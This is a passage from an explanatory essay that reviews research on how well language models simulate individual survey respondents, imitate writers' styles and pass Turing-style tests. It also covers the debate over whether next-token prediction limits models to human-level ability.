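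It isn't a strict ceiling, though. Anna sometimes picks B or C, but as with the continuations A, B and C, a model that always gives her most likely answer, A, can match her more often than she matches herself. So a simulation can gain accuracy by removing variation that real people have.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script by sociologists about people's life stories and views on society. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games for money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later. The team put each participant's full interview, about 6,500 words on average, into a language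 model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

The survey questions had 3.7 options on average, so random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. The simulations were right 69 percent of the time, and the participants matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline result of 85 percent, which is easy to misread as the share of answers that were right. Simulations that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent on the same scale, so the interview made a useful but fairly modest improvement.

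In a later revision of the study, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 survey answers as well as the interviews. The simulations then matched about 73 percent of people's answers, while people matched about 80 percent of their own. Some of the simulated answers required little prediction, because the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

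The simulations did much worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average. The simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from guessing the group's average for everybody. A model that the team trained on participants' own responses reduced the error to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer, as the "always A" strategy does.

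### Simulated people are too alike

A simulation can also score well while capturing very little about the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and had the model predict each person's answers. They scored accuracy by distance, so predicting 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83 percent.

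| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The questions only | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the predictions match who answers higher than whom. If two people answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is as far off as predicting 3 and 5, but only the second prediction gets the difference between them right. The correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own.

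This seems hard to reconcile with the interview results. Park and colleagues checked for the same problem in their revision and found it in the simulations that had only demographic facts. Those agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the actual person only 61 percent. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent, so the simulations were closer to the person than to the generic simulation. Peng and colleagues used different information and a different model, and they asked about unfamiliar topics, where the old answers may have been less relevant. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better in their tests, so I suspect the questions explain the difference, but nobody has separated these causes.

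Even with better information, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. In the revised study, their spread was 70 percent of the human spread with demographic facts and 87 percent with the full information. The simulated people were also too consistent, since their answers to one question predicted their answers to others better than real people's do. In five psychology experiments, the simulations overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of about five, so a researcher who used them to plan a real experiment would recruit far too few people.

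Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-question workplace survey as real Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 on the study's overall measure of similarity to human data. A statistical formula with no language model, fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. The models used a narrower part of the answer scale than people did, and a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from the human ones, usually almost perfectly. Telling the models to avoid these biases, or showing them real people's answers, did not close the gap.

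The theoretical conflict between variety and validity can't explain this. Every option on a five-point scale is a valid answer, so the models could have spread their answers more widely without making any "errors".

Matching a population is easier than matching its members, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that uses no interviews or individual records. On opinion surveys of kinds included in its training data, about 6 percent of the model's answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

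### Imitating the way somebody writes

A letter has no fixed list of options, so researchers who study writing style use authorship verification programs, which judge whether two texts have the same author based on habits such as word choice and punctuation. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models imitate more than 400 ordinary writers. The models could partly imitate them in news articles and emails, but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally.

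*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how closely a model's imitations match a blogger's own posts. On its similarity scale, posts by the same blogger scored 0.76 on average, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.63. Imitations by the open model Qwen 3 scored only about 0.5 against the blogger they were supposed to imitate, so they were less like that blogger's posts than another blogger's posts were on average. The score changed little whether the prompt contained five of the blogger's posts, a description of their style, or nothing about them.

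The prompts did have some effect. When Sawant compared the generated texts with each other, the program could usually tell which ones imitated the same blogger. But the model's own style was much stronger than these differences. (He used fairly small open models and blog posts from 1999 to 2004, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the strongest models.)

Using a language model as the judge gave misleading results. Sawant had the model list five typical traits of each blogger's style and then look for them in new texts. It found 54 percent of the traits in imitations based on a style description, but only 43 percent in the blogger's real posts. Sawant's explanation is that a language model had also written the descriptions, so the imitations contained the kind of traits the judge was looking for. The imitations were closer to caricatures than to the bloggers' real writing.

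Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six commercial models on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. Each model got three of a person's reviews and had to write a new one about another type of product. An imitation counted as successful if it was close enough to the originals for a verification program to accept both as one person's work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, and the other five models at most 3 percent.

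Gemini, the one model that did well at writing what a person might have written, did so largely by copying what the person had already written. In 200 reviews, 743 of its sentences were identical to ones in the prompt, while only 58 sentences occurred in both halves of the reviewers' own work. An instruction not to copy lowered Gemini's count only to 690.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that simple prompts to GPT-4o also fail against other verification methods. But more elaborate attacks can work. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which the best attack fooled a verification system 78 percent of the time.

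Training a model on a writer's work can make its imitations more convincing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. When the models had only a prompt, readers with the same kind of degree strongly preferred the human imitations. The team then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After this training, the expert readers judged the AI passage more faithful to the author's style 74 percent of the time, and general readers did so 80 percent of the time. A leading AI detector flagged 97 percent of the earlier AI passages but only 3 percent of the new ones. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

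The strong house style that Sawant found is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But the readers compared the model with other people imitating the author, so beating a good imitation of Margaret Atwood doesn't show that it can write what she would have written. Most people also haven't written several books for a model to learn from, although success in this study did not depend on how much an author had published.

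### Passing as human

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, he started from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether a judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers usually run today, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the best-known recent experiment. In results first released in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of person. Without such a prompt, the models did not pass. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that models with the right prompts can show the same tone, humour and fallibility as people.

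A model can pass as human without matching a person's words exactly, because the judge doesn't know what that person would have written. Two people answering the same question almost never use the same words, yet both pass as human. A model that recited a chapter of *Harry Potter* would fail at once, even though its output matched a human text exactly.

The model's imitation was also imperfect. If its conversation had been just like a person's, judges would have picked it half the time, not 73 percent of the time. The judges noticed differences between the model and the people but mistook them for signs that the model was the person. A judge who reversed each of those choices would have been right 73 percent of the time.

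A Finnish study had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of its training data than English. Their judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices and were undecided in 3 cases. Judges relied heavily on colloquial language as a sign of a human, and choices made on this basis were wrong more often than right. One misled judge, for example, pointed to a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better. With only 36 games, the study can't rule out that Finnish judges have a real advantage and would be right about two-thirds of the time.

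A model that passes as human in text may not pass in other tasks. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken conversations, people correctly judged whether a speaker was human or a machine 73 percent of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between people and AI is narrowing, based on more than 72,000 short tests on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and guessing where people will look in an image.

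Machines can sometimes detect differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two dialogues was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78 percent of the time. Models also have recognisable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that each Claude, GPT and Gemini model writes most like another model from the same company. A model's text can therefore pass as human with ordinary judges but differ from human text in ways a program can measure. The models trained on one author's books show that these differences can become much harder to detect.

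### Is predicting people harder than being one?

In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because the model is trained to predict the text, and predicting text can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists the number 3233 followed by its prime factors, 53 and 61. The person who made the list could choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 3233 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, the list is still easy to write, but the factors are practically impossible to predict. The same is true of a page that shows the scrambled output of a hash function followed by the original text, because a hash function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse.

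Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story. Both report what happened, so predicting them may require knowing more about the world than the writer knew beforehand. Somebody may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. Someone making up a nonsense word can choose anything, but a predictor would need to know that person incredibly well to give the right word a 20 percent chance. A mind that could predict exactly which mistakes you will make would not have to be as error-prone as you, just as an actress can play a fool without being one. Yudkowsky concluded that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

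"Simulators," published by the pseudonymous writer Janus in 2022, also separates a model from the people it imitates. It argues that a pretrained model has learned rules for how text develops, somewhat as the laws of physics govern how events unfold. Running the model produces characters, but the model is not any of them. Janus described a user who got a poor answer, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a better one. The first answer reflected the kind of text the model was continuing, not the limit of its ability. Janus therefore thought a model could learn more from a dataset than the dataset's most capable author knew.

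In a published reply to Yudkowsky, a critic agreed that learning to predict text does not cap ability at the human level, but called parts of his reasoning confused. Human brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Physicists who analyse particle collisions already predict something extremely complicated. The critic therefore saw no general sense in which the models' task is harder than the brain's. People and models differ in their data, design, and resources.

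The critic's other main point was that we can't infer much about what a system with limited resources will learn from a task just because the task is very hard. Predicting lottery numbers is very hard, for example, but we can't tell much from that about the minds of people who try. A model would waste its capacity trying to predict nonsense words or random slips. Where people's mistakes follow a pattern, the most efficient way to predict them may be to reproduce the steps that led to them, which would make the model more like a human.

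Another participant in the debate gave the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, which is unimpressive. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitation stops at human level, and that he didn't think the tasks differ in difficulty if both must be done perfectly.

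On that narrower claim he seems to be right, and the critic agreed. The loss does not limit a model to the ability of the people in its data. If learning to factor numbers or to understand an experiment lowers the loss, training will favour it. But the argument doesn't show whether a real model will get that far. Greater ability also won't improve predictions where the text depends on a free choice that the context doesn't reveal, because there the model has reached the entropy floor.

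The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the training task doesn't tell us what kind of thinking it produces. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they solve an equation. The post also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, which is nothing like looking up which token usually comes next. This is a good reply to the claim that a next-token predictor can't reason, but it doesn't show how well any particular model reasons.

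Evidence from real models is consistent with there being no cap. Even GPT-3 guessed the next token more accurately than people, and OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. However, developers also reward recent models for correct solutions during training, so the mathematical results don't show how far imitation alone would have taken them.

Greater ability can even make a model worse at imitating a particular person. On questions with a right answer, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested tended to show perfect knowledge where the real people did not. They also made more rational choices than the people did. To match those people, the models would have needed to give the same wrong answers.
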